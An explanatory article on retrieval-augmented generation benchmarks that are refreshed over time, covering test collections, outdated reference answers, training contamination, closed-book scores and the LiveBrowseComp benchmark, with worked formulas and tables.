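# Benchmarks for retrieval-augmented generation that are refreshed over time

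## What does a RAG benchmark contain, and which parts can be refreshed?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and gives them to a language model, which then writes the answer. A RAG benchmark is a standard test of such systems. It contains at least a set of questions with known answers and a corpus, the collection of documents that a system can search. Most RAG benchmarks are static, meaning that their questions, reference answers and corpus do not change after release. A refreshed benchmark has dated releases, each of which replaces or updates some of these parts. Developers refresh benchmarks because facts change and because newer models have often already learned the old answers.

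### One question, from search to answer

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a set of about 113,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia, gives a sample question about the Seattle rock band Mother Love Bone: what was the earlier band of the member who died just before the album "Apple" came out? Finding the answer, Malfunkshun, takes two articles. According to the article on Mother Love Bone, the singer, Andrew Wood, died days before the album's scheduled release. According to the article on the album "Return to Olympus", Wood had also sung for Malfunkshun.

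A RAG system prepares its documents before any question arrives. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that named the method, Lewis, Perez and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. They then computed a vector for each passage, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The retriever turns each incoming question into a vector too and returns the k passages whose vectors match it best. (Older retrievers such as BM25 instead score passages by the words they share with the question, and they remain hard to beat.) The generator, a language model, then reads the question and the passages and writes an answer. For the Mother Love Bone question, a good retriever would return passages from both articles, and the generator would have to combine their information.

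In the version by Lewis and colleagues, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives to a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator outputs y given that passage. Many later systems skip the sum and paste all the passages into one prompt. Others search more than once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agentic" for systems in which code around the model calls tools and feeds the results back in a loop. Such a system could first look up who died, then search for the singer's earlier band.

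The generator also has parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights without looking anything up. It may already be able to answer questions about Malfunkshun this way. On one question set, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A benchmark that records only the final answer cannot distinguish those cases from successful retrieval.

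### What the benchmark has to supply

For language models in general, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, define a static benchmark as a set of inputs, a set of expected outputs and a function that scores a model's outputs against them. A RAG benchmark needs more, because there is a search to test as well. Its parts are:

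- a corpus
- questions
- reference answers, which are the answers that the benchmark counts as correct (some questions have several)
- relevance judgements, which record whether a document helps to answer a question
- a scoring rule

Relevance judgements are the hardest part to get complete, and a retriever gets no credit for returning a useful page that nobody has judged. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that ties eleven datasets to one copy of Wikipedia. One of them, Natural Questions, is a set of real queries to the Google search engine. Each question came with a single Wikipedia page as evidence, although other pages might do just as well. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues paid crowd workers to look for more, which brought the average to 1.57 evidence pages per question.

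The usual measures follow from these parts. Recall at k is the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first k results. Answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the system's answer matches the reference answer. The match is either word for word, ignoring case and punctuation, or decided by an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader). Faithfulness is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. A faithful answer is still wrong if it was copied from an outdated page, and a model can answer correctly from memory even when the retrieved passages don't support the answer.

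Petroni and colleagues also tried a stricter score, which gives points for an answer only if the system ranks a complete set of evidence pages at the top. Under this rule, the RAG system's score fell from 44.4% to 32.7% on Natural Questions and from 27.0% to 3.2% on HotpotQA, where every question needs two pages. So a large part of the ordinary score came from answers without the full listed evidence. The stricter score still doesn't measure faithfulness because, as they point out, the pages could even come from a different system, and finding the right page does not prove that the generator used it.

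### The room left for retrieval

A RAG score is easier to interpret alongside two other scores. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly with no documents and no search. Gold-context accuracy is the share it answers correctly when given the documents containing the answer. A model's score with a real retriever normally falls between the two, so the gap between them shows how much retrieval can affect the score on that benchmark.

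The room, which is gold-context accuracy g minus closed-book accuracy c, affects how far apart two retrievers score. Suppose that a retriever finds the right document for a share r of the questions, independently of what the model already knows, and that the model scores g when the document is there and c when it is missing. The expected score is then c + r(g − c). The expected scores of two retrievers with shares r₁ and r₂ differ by (r₁ − r₂)(g − c), which is proportional to the room. The figures below are invented.

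| | Benchmark the model largely knows | Benchmark about recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Gold-context accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Room for retrieval | 15 points | 55 points |
| Score if the retriever finds 60% of the documents | 89% | 73% |
| Score if the retriever finds 90% of the documents | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| Visible difference between the retrievers | 4.5 points | 16.5 points |

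Both columns show the same retrievers. On a test of 200 questions, the difference in the left-hand column is nine questions. Chance could easily produce a difference that small or hide a real one of that size.

When the questions are new, measured values look broadly like the right-hand column. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions written from one day's news. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model, got 54.0% right without any context. Given the source article, most models above roughly 3 or 4 billion parameters reached 90–95%, which leaves room for retrieval to add around 40 points. Models of a billion parameters or fewer reached only about 55–60% even with the article, so their limit is weak reading, which a better retriever cannot fix.

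The closed-book score on the day's news was 54%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Li and colleagues attribute much of the difference to long-running stories about which the models already had background. Some questions based on new articles also asked about old facts. For example, one asks in which year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957).

Retrieval sometimes lowers a generator's score, although the simple formula assumes it never does. When Petroni and colleagues added a retriever to the generator BART in their KILT experiments, its score on Natural Questions rose from 21.8% to 41.3%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, its score rose by less than 8 points from 78.9%. On ELI5, which asks for long explanations and scores them by overlap with a reference text, its score fell slightly.

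### The fixed collection and its strengths

Most of these parts are older than language models. In the 1960s the librarian Cyril Cleverdon compared ways of indexing documents at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, using 1,400 documents and 225 requests. According to *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), Cleverdon employed a team to go through the entire collection by hand for every request. A set of documents, requests and relevance judgements like this is called a test collection, and the method is called the Cranfield approach. The main venue for it today is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992.

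Reading every document, as Cleverdon did, became impossible as collections grew. *TREC*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, puts the standard TREC collections at 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics. Human judges therefore read only a pool of the top results (usually the top 100) from every participating system. The scoring treats all documents outside the pool as irrelevant.

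*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) lists the deliberate simplifications behind the approach. The first is the assumption that the documents and the information needs are fixed, which refreshed benchmarks drop.

The judgements in a test collection take a lot of human work to produce, but researchers can then use them to score any later system that searches the same documents for the same topics, with no further human work. A researcher can try a dozen variants in an afternoon. Every system also faces identical conditions, so a difference in scores can be attributed to the systems. *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2002) makes both points in comparing test collections with studies of live users, which cost more and give the experimenter less control.

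TREC used a new collection each year, so a change in scores from one year to the next could come from the systems or from the collection. To compare their systems under identical conditions, the developers of SMART, a long-standing participant, kept a frozen copy of each one from the first eight conferences and ran them all on all eight collections. Within each collection, the latest versions scored about twice as high as the earliest.

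People have criticized the Cranfield method for nearly as long as it has existed. Voorhees (2019), in *The Evolution of Cranfield*, argues that it succeeded largely because of its limitations, because ranking documents is close enough to what users do to be informative and abstract enough to be affordable. Old collections can also remain useful. Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, found that the collection from the eighth TREC still evaluates neural retrievers reliably, which they credit to its deep and varied pools. Other collections have held up less well. When Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, judged by hand the documents that were missing relevance judgments in a collection on COVID-19, the scores of retrievers that do not rely on matching words rose significantly.

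The best-known static benchmarks for RAG and its retrievers all follow the Cranfield pattern:

- Natural Questions takes its questions from Google users and its answers from Wikipedia pages.
- HotpotQA requires evidence from more than one passage. In one setting the system gets the two right paragraphs mixed with eight distractors, and in another it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.
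- KILT puts both of these and nine other datasets on a single Wikipedia snapshot of 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles.
- BEIR gathers 18 retrieval datasets, again including Natural Questions and HotpotQA, in one format of corpus, queries and relevance judgements. It tests the retriever alone.

### Answers, questions, corpus, or everything

A maintainer who wants to refresh a benchmark can replace its parts separately, and the choice affects what a new score means.

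The smallest change is to update only the reference answers. FreshQA keeps its set of about 600 questions, and people revise the answers as the world changes. A maintainer can also bring in new questions and leave the corpus alone. Petroni and colleagues did this for KILT by obtaining a portion of Natural Questions that its creators had never published and using it as the new test set. This guards against systems that have learned the published questions, but the facts being tested are no newer.

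Replacing a benchmark's corpus without updating its reference answers can cause correct responses to be marked wrong. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked their system who held each position, first with a Wikipedia index from one date and then with an index from the other, without retraining the model. When the index and the reference answers came from the same year, the system got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the 2018 index and the 2016 answers, accuracy was 12%. The system was correctly reporting what the newer pages contained, but a benchmark with a new corpus and old answers would have recorded a collapse in accuracy. The test used only positions that had changed hands, so the drop would be much smaller on an ordinary mixture of questions.

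The text that supports an answer can change even when the facts stay the same. To build KILT, Petroni and colleagues had to find each dataset's original evidence passages again in a 2019 Wikipedia snapshot. They dropped test and development items whose passages no longer had a close enough match in wording, which removed an average of 18% of those items across all tasks except entity linking. Many of the discarded answers were probably still correct.

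A corpus can also grow. Li and colleagues kept their questions the same and enlarged the news corpus from one day to ten. With three retrieved passages and the same 8-billion-parameter generator, accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.2% with BM25, and from 77.7% to 68.6% with DPR, the kind of vector-based retriever that Lewis and colleagues had used. The gap between the two retrievers widened from about 16 points to 23, although neither retriever had changed.

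The most thorough refresh replaces the questions, answers and corpus together. This best separates the benchmark from what models already know, but scores from before and after the refresh are no longer directly comparable. SMART's developers needed frozen systems to recover that comparison.

Whatever the maintainer replaces, the system searches either a snapshot, which is a stored copy of the corpus from one date, or the live web. Everyone who downloads a snapshot searches the same documents, and a test can be repeated years later. Li and colleagues release each day's news in this form and ask users to cite a signature that identifies the exact version of the question set. The live web is closer to what people use and needs no storage, but two systems tested a month apart search different corpora, through a search engine that may itself have changed. Nobody can list all the relevant pages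 on the live web, so true recall can't be measured. The word "dynamic" is used both for benchmarks with new questions every week and a frozen corpus and for those with old questions and live search.

### From dated news to automated pipelines

Recent benchmarks first dated their questions, then replaced them regularly, and later replaced them without human work. StreamingQA (2022) ordered 36,800 question-answer pairs by date across 14 years of news, so that researchers could test how a model adapts to new information at a given point in the past. It has not changed since publication. RealTime QA (2023) took about 30 new questions a week from news quizzes at outlets such as CNN. FreshQA (2024) kept the same questions, and people revised the answers.

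RealTime QA and FreshQA both depended on human work, and Li and colleagues criticise them for it. They describe RealTime QA as small and tied to other people's quizzes, and FreshQA as costly to maintain and reliant on a single team. From 2025 on, automated pipelines took over writing the questions. OKBench and DRAGOn generate them from news, and LiveSearchBench from changes in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. OKBench typically produces about 2,000 questions per run, compared with 30 a week for RealTime QA, but no person checks most of OKBench's questions.

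### Four ways to go stale

The terms "outdated" and "contaminated" cover at least four problems in RAG benchmarks, which require different repairs.

Answer drift occurs when a change in the world makes a correct reference answer wrong, as with the 82 leaders. Updating the answers is enough to fix it if the corpus contains the new ones.

Models can absorb the knowledge that a benchmark tests. Chen and colleagues describe the best-known form, training contamination, in which the benchmark's own data end up in a model's training data. A model can also learn the underlying fact from Wikipedia without ever seeing the question. In both cases, closed-book accuracy rises, which leaves less room for retrieval to improve the answers. Rewording the questions does not restore that room, so a refresh needs facts that the models have not yet learned.

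Developers tune to the test when they choose retrievers, prompts and passage lengths by their scores on the same questions, until the choices work better on them than on similar questions. Fixed collections are attractive because they are quick and cheap to reuse, but this also makes such tuning easy. New questions can help even if they concern old facts.

Search-time contamination occurs when a system with web access retrieves a page containing the benchmark's questions or answers during the test. Using a stored corpus without such pages prevents this. New questions also prevent it on the live web, but only until somebody posts them.

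The last three of these faults tend to inflate scores. Answer drift lowers the score of a system that finds the current fact and raises the score of a model that repeats the old one from memory. These errors can partly cancel on an ageing benchmark, so a steady average score from year to year is weak evidence that the test is still sound.

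## How do correct reference answers become wrong?

SelfAware, a question set from 2023, includes a question about which country has the most people and has "China" as the reference answer. India has since overtaken China, an example of answer drift, so a system that answers "India" is marked wrong.

How quickly a reference answer becomes wrong depends on the question. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from those whose answers change within an hour to those whose answers never change, such as the chemical symbol for gold. About 28% of the questions have answers that change at irregular intervals. For example, the leader of the Olympic medal table can change quickly during the Games and then stays the same until the next ones. Answers to financial questions are among the fastest to change. In *LiveSearch* (2026), a test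 of agents that search professional financial sources, 56 of 85 reference answers differed between two dates in mid-September 2026.

Other answers change all at once. The questions in *ViAdminShift* (2026) concern Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025. The benchmark stores the answers from before and after the reform, so a grader can tell outdated answers from other mistakes. Most benchmarks store only one answer per question, so anyone who wants to measure their drift has to find the current answers first.

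### Measuring drift in five benchmarks

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the reference answers in five benchmarks with the answers of eight language models and with information they found on the web on 18 and 19 July 2025. The benchmarks were TriviaQA (trivia), BoolQ (yes/no questions), Natural Questions, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and SelfAware.

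They first used Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to pick out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a checkable answer that can change. The model classified each question three times, and they kept the majority label. On 150 questions that people had also labelled, it found every time-sensitive question and classified 90% of the 150 correctly. Its only errors were therefore questions it wrongly labelled time-sensitive, and the reported scores imply that these made up about one in six of the questions it selected.

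A search program then looked for the current answers. Wikipedia supplied the source for only 22.3% of the questions. For the others, the program split each question into smaller ones and searched Google until a language model judged the evidence sufficient or it had made 15 searches. Three reviewers checked 105 of the results and found 89.5% accurate. Finally, an LLM judge decided whether two answers stated the same fact.

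For N time-sensitive questions, let yᵢ be the reference answer to question i, yᵢ* the current answer and ŷᵢ the model's answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Jiang and colleagues define three measures:

- The Dataset Drift Score (DDS) is the share of questions whose reference answer differs from the current answer: DDS = (1/N) Σ 1[yᵢ ≠ yᵢ*]
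- The Evaluation Misleading Rate (EMR) is the share of questions on which the model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong: EMR = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ* and ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ]
- The Temporal Alignment Gap (TAG) is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the reference answers: TAG = (1/N) Σ (1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ*] − 1[ŷᵢ = yᵢ])

On the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer 37.0% of the time and the reference answer 23.9% of the time, a gap of 13 points. This gap equals the misleading rate minus the share of questions on which the model earns a point for an outdated answer. The misleading rate was 24.1%, so the model must have earned points for outdated answers on about 11% of the questions.

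### How much of a benchmark is outdated?

| Benchmark | Questions | Time-sensitive share | Drift score (share of time-sensitive questions outdated) | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
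| SelfAware (2023) | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The published drift scores range from 24% to 64%, but they cover only the time-sensitive questions. The last column comes from the paper's peer review, where a reviewer multiplied each drift score by the share of questions that are time-sensitive and complained that the paper had left out the result. Jiang and colleagues replied that this product understates the problem because the bias arises only within the time-sensitive subset. The last column gives the most points a system can lose to drift on the whole benchmark, while the drift score applies to anyone who tests only on time-sensitive questions.

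The misleading rates range from 7.6% to 24.1% and exceed 10% in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's rate of 24.1% lowers its measured accuracy on Natural Questions as a whole by about 2.5 points, and undeserved credit offsets about 1.1 points of that loss.

The two extreme drift scores are probably wrong, because they conflict with other numbers in the same paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. Its answer also matched the reference on 60.7% of the questions and contradicted it on another 17.1%. The reference must still be correct for the 60.7%, so at most 39% of the questions can be outdated. On about 30% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini matched either the current answer or the reference but not both, so those questions must be outdated. BoolQ's true drift score should therefore be between 30% and 39%, well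 below the published 63.8%. The same calculation for Natural Questions gives at least 35%, while the published score is 24.2%.

Both published figures match Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy against current answers on the same benchmark to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. The other three scores pass this check to within about a point. A fairer summary of the study is that about a third of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers.

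Even that figure is uncertain. About one in ten of the retrieved "current" answers was wrong, and a wrong answer will usually disagree with a sound reference answer and so count as drift. If every wrong answer counts as drift, a measured drift of 30% corresponds to a true drift of about 22%. Other errors lower the figure. The false alarms add questions whose answers cannot drift, and the model judging the evidence was prompted to accept information that was "not the most recent".

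The choice of models also limits how far the study's results apply to newer systems. It tested seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini, all released between July 2023 and September 2024, and all answered from memory. A newer model or one with web search should give the current answer more often, so outdated reference answers would cause more of its correct answers to be marked wrong.

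### What outdated answers do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 200 of them time-sensitive, and 30% of those 200 have outdated reference answers. Then 60 reference answers are wrong, and a system that is right about everything today can score at most 94%, while a system that knows only the facts as of the release date can still score 100%. In general, if t is the share of questions that are time-sensitive and the drift score d is the share of those with outdated reference answers, the maximum score for an up-to-date system is 1 − t·d.

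Drift can therefore reverse a close ranking. For example, system A might answer 90% of the questions correctly by today's facts, while system B stopped learning at the release date and answered 86% correctly by the facts at that time. If A's errors are spread evenly across the questions, the benchmark gives A 84.6% and B 86%.

The measured gaps differ between models. On BoolQ, all four of Meta's Llama models agreed more often with the old answers than with the current ones, by 8 to 12 points. The other four models agreed more often with the current answers, by 3 to 5 points. Across all five benchmarks, Jiang and colleagues found a positive gap in 70% of the combinations.

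### An old passage can override newer knowledge

Each BoolQ question comes with a passage of text, which the results so far left out. When Jiang and colleagues added the passage, most models moved towards the old answer:

| Model | TAG without the passage | TAG with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 | −14.9 |
| Ministral 8B | +4.9 | −15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.7 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.4 | −21.3 |
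| Llama 2 7B | −7.8 | −7.6 |

The effect looks larger on the outdated questions alone. If these make up about 30% of the time-sensitive questions and GPT-4o-mini always answered yes or no, it gave the old answer to about 43% of them without the passage and about 75% with it. In many cases the model could apparently give the current answer but switched to the old one when the prompt included an older text. A RAG system can make the same error when its retriever returns an old page.

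It isn't clear that the models did anything wrong. BoolQ tests reading comprehension, and answering from the passage is what it was built to measure. The prompt contained only the question and the passage, with no instruction about whether to follow the passage or give today's answer.

### Right about the corpus or right about the world

An answer can be correct in the sense that it matches the documents in the corpus or in the sense that it is true today. When a benchmark comes out, its answers are usually correct in both senses, so its makers have little reason to say which one they are testing. After answer drift, an answer may still match the documents but no longer be true.

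Reference answers stay correct if the corpus is frozen along with them and the task is to answer from that corpus. A system that searches KILT's Wikipedia snapshot from August 2019 and names the person who held an office at that time has found and read the right page, even if someone else holds the office now. The task is harder if the corpus contains both old and new pages, because the system must choose between them. A benchmark with a frozen corpus can test retrieval and reading for years, but it can't show whether a system would give users current facts.

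Outdated reference answers become a problem when a system uses newer information, either from live search or from the generator's parametric knowledge. For example, a model trained in 2026 may ignore a 2019 passage and name the current prime minister, which the benchmark marks as wrong. If the question is "Who is the prime minister?", the current name is a reasonable answer because the question gives no date. Marking it wrong is fair if the question asks who was prime minister in August 2019, or if the system was told to answer only from the supplied documents.

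Stored answers can become outdated quickly on the live web. In *WebFovea*, Han (2026), who developed a web agent, used 100 public tasks from a benchmark of live websites and found that some reference answers no longer matched the sites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), a study of web agents, reports that 47% of tasks were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. That figure is not comparable with a drift score because it includes tasks that became impossible when a site changed its layout or removed a feature.

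*EverydayBench* (2026) shows how quickly answers can go out of date. Its judge checks each claim against the live page that the agent cites, not against a fixed answer key. The developers stored the agents' outputs for 77 everyday tasks and had the same outputs judged again later. The mean score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and to 61.4% after 30. Prices, review counts and available dates are typical of the details that expire.

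The comparison between agents stayed largely stable in that test, whereas Jiang and colleagues found differences. A likely reason is that the EverydayBench agents had all retrieved information from the web at about the same time, so their answers were similarly out of date, while the models in the other study had learned their facts in different periods. Drift is more likely to distort a comparison between an old model and a new one, or between a model without search and one with it, than a comparison between systems that use equally recent information.

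### Reference answers that were never right

Some reference answers are wrong for reasons unrelated to time. In their reply to the reviewer, Jiang and colleagues gave an example of an outdated BoolQ passage. The question is whether you have to pay to use the ITV Hub, a British streaming service, and the reference answer is yes. Viewers can now watch for free with adverts or pay to avoid them. But the old passage describes ITV Hub+, a paid service without adverts, and does not say that the ordinary service cost money, so the answer may have been wrong from the beginning.

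Defects of this kind are common. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned up a well-known set of short factual questions by comparing the sources for 1,218 of them. They removed 101 that were ambiguous or whose sources gave different answers, and then another 44 whose numerical answers they could not reconcile.

An audit of medical benchmarks found few outdated reference answers, though one might expect many in medicine. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) used a language model to check 612 reference answers, and 125 of the problems it flagged were upheld in a second review. Of these, 63 were classed as ambiguous questions, 37 as questions with an acceptable alternative answer, 22 as wrong answers and 3 as outdated answers. The 612 questions were not a random sample, since most were questions on which the leading models had disagreed or that all twelve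 models had missed. Still, updating the answers for changes since release, as people do by hand for FreshQA, would have fixed only 3 of the 125 problems.

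## Can a system score well without using what it retrieves?

A system can score well without using what it retrieves if its language model already knows the answers. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 74 HotpotQA questions to OpenAI's GPT-5 without any documents, and it answered half of them correctly. A RAG system built on GPT-5 may get those 37 questions right however badly its retriever works.

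### Copied questions and learned facts

Training contamination may explain some of these answers, and facts learned from ordinary sources such as Wikipedia may explain others.

Developers usually check for contamination by searching the training data for copied text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a typical search. The team looked for training documents that shared eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) with a test item from any of 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected data source, 0.026% of documents matched. The team acknowledges that this search misses paraphrased or translated test items.

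Methods for removing test items from training data can miss many reworded duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. When they ran published decontamination methods on these duplicates, the best single method removed 6.5% of them.

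The duplicates can also raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, mixed in at about the rate such duplicates occur naturally. Accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. These are coding and reasoning tests, so the figures don't carry over directly to factual questions. But text matching can also miss reworded factual questions, because it compares wording and not content.

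A model often learns the answer to a factual question from a good encyclopedia article or news story, which no developer would want to delete from the training data. Cleaning the data therefore can't stop models from answering from memory. The simplest way to detect this is a closed-book test, which asks the questions without giving the model any retrieved documents.

*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) reports a closed-book test used to choose a generator for experiments on search agents. Without retrieval, a DeepSeek model matched the reference answer on 36.65% of 3,869 benchmark questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. The paper treats DeepSeek's score as a sign of contamination, but a closed-book test cannot distinguish contamination from ordinary knowledge of the facts. The experiments used Qwen because it answered fewer questions correctly without retrieval, so the scores would depend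 more on what the agents found. This is an easy fix for research on retrievers, but it does not help anyone who wants to test a system with the strongest generator.

### How memory hides a better retriever

The earlier formula for a RAG score can be written more simply as

S = c + (1 − c)q

Here c is again closed-book accuracy, and q is the share of the remaining questions that the model can answer with retrieval, which requires both finding the document and reading it. Suppose one retriever has a q of 0.8 and another has a q of 0.5. If the model knows none of the answers (c = 0), the systems score 80% and 50%, a gap of 30 points. If it knows 60% of them (c = 0.6), they score 92% and 80%, a gap of 12 points. Both systems get the known questions right, so at 60% a benchmark of 1,000 questions compares the retrievers on only 400.

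Anyone who has measured S and c can also solve for q:

q = (S − c)/(1 − c)

Like the earlier version, this one assumes that retrieval never makes the model miss a question it could have answered from memory. In *PAIRS* (2025), a system selected some questions to answer from the model's memory alone. On some datasets, these answers were more accurate than answers to the same questions written with retrieved passages. Tests of search agents have since produced much stronger evidence against the assumption.

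### Searching for what the model already suspects

BrowseComp (2025) is a static benchmark of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. Scores on it have risen fast. The survey *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (August 2026) lists a best result of 91.2%, by the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBrowseComp*, asked how much of such scores comes from searching. They first tested six models without tools on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks for agents. Each model had four attempts at every question, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right (pass@4). The 24 scores averaged 38.9% and ranged from 20.4% to 62.0%. On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions from memory and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4%.

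With tools, MiniMax scored 73.0% and DeepSeek 69.8%, but the order reverses when we solve for q, the share of questions a model didn't know that it answered with search. That share is about 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek. Answers from memory could therefore mislead leaderboard readers about which model uses search better. The estimate is shaky, though, because Fan and colleagues turned off DeepSeek's reasoning mode for the closed-book test and did not control MiniMax's, so DeepSeek may know more than its 20.4% score suggests.

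Pass@4 is a generous measure, and closed-book scores vary widely between models. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp in a single turn without retrieval, while several open models built on a much smaller Qwen model averaged 1.5%. They call answering from the model's own knowledge internal leakage, to separate it from cases where an agent finds the test's answers online. A closed-book score therefore depends as much on the model as on the benchmark, and it has to be measured again for each new model.

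Fan and colleagues also traced the key information in each of the agents' search queries back to its first appearance, either in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. For every model, more than half of the queries came from its own reasoning, and the share passed 60% in the later rounds of a search. They conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and then use the web to confirm it.

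This evidence is weaker than the closed-book scores, because a guess can come from clues in the question as well as from memory, and guessing first and then checking is a sensible way to do research. It is harder to explain away that the models often failed to use what they found. When a search returned a document supporting the answer, they used that support in their reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

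### Removing the evidence

For the third test, Fan and colleagues used BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the benchmark with a fixed library of documents that annotators have labelled for each question. They removed every document that supported an answer, so the agents could still search but found only irrelevant documents and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. The scores are again pass@4.

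| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

With the evidence gone, q is zero and the simple formula gives S = c, so the average should have stayed at the closed-book score of 26.1%. It fell to 6.2%, so when given useless search results, the models lost at least three quarters of the answers they could give from memory.

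One way to repair the formula is to add a factor k, the share of known answers that the model still gives after searching:

S = kc + (1 − c)q

The gap between two retrievers becomes c(k₁ − k₂) + (1 − c)(q₁ − q₂). In the earlier example with c at 0.6, suppose the better retriever preserves all the known answers (k = 1) and the worse one preserves 80% of them (k = 0.8). The gap is then 24 points instead of 12. So memory shrinks the gap between retrievers less than the simple formula implies, if bad results cause the model to get questions wrong that it could have answered from memory.

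It is unclear how much of the fall comes from the search results, because the two conditions used different instructions. Models were told to make their best guess and commit to it in the closed-book condition, but to investigate rigorously and cross-check credible sources in the search condition. An agent that ran out of steps while searching had to answer from the information it had gathered. An agent that finds no support and declines to guess gets no credit in this test, although many users would prefer that behavior. Repeating the search test on the stripped library with the instruction to guess would show how much of the fall is due to caution.

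### Questions about the last 90 days

Fan and colleagues responded by building LiveBrowseComp, a benchmark of 335 questions written by people. Each question depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. These facts come from six continuously updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes.

Recent facts can still be well known, so the researchers filtered out major events. For example, they narrowed about 459,000 news articles to roughly 1,000 and favoured films with few votes and no box-office income. They also dropped facts that might change within the 90 days, such as league standings.

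The writers then worked backwards from a fact to a difficult question. One question started from an eight-minute documentary released in March 2026. It describes the film's two production companies, one of which shares its name with a budgeting method from the 1970s, and asks for the film's title. The answer need not be new. Another question leads from a software flaw disclosed in 2026 to an older flaw in a different program, and its answer is the year 2020.

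Separate teams checked the questions in several ways:

- They followed the writer's chain of evidence and looked for other valid answers, including any that four language models produced in eight attempts each.
- Three people tried to solve each question by web search, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes.
- They searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they found replacements for all of them.

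Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the 11 models tested averaged 28.0% to 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop from BrowseComp ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, a wider range than the 25 to 40 points given in the paper's abstract.

A harder set of questions would also lower the scores. To test this, a new group of people tried questions from both benchmarks and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% on BrowseComp and 31% on LiveBrowseComp, in similar times. This is good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, but it is less conclusive for agents, which depend on a search service and a page reader that may handle obscure new pages badly.

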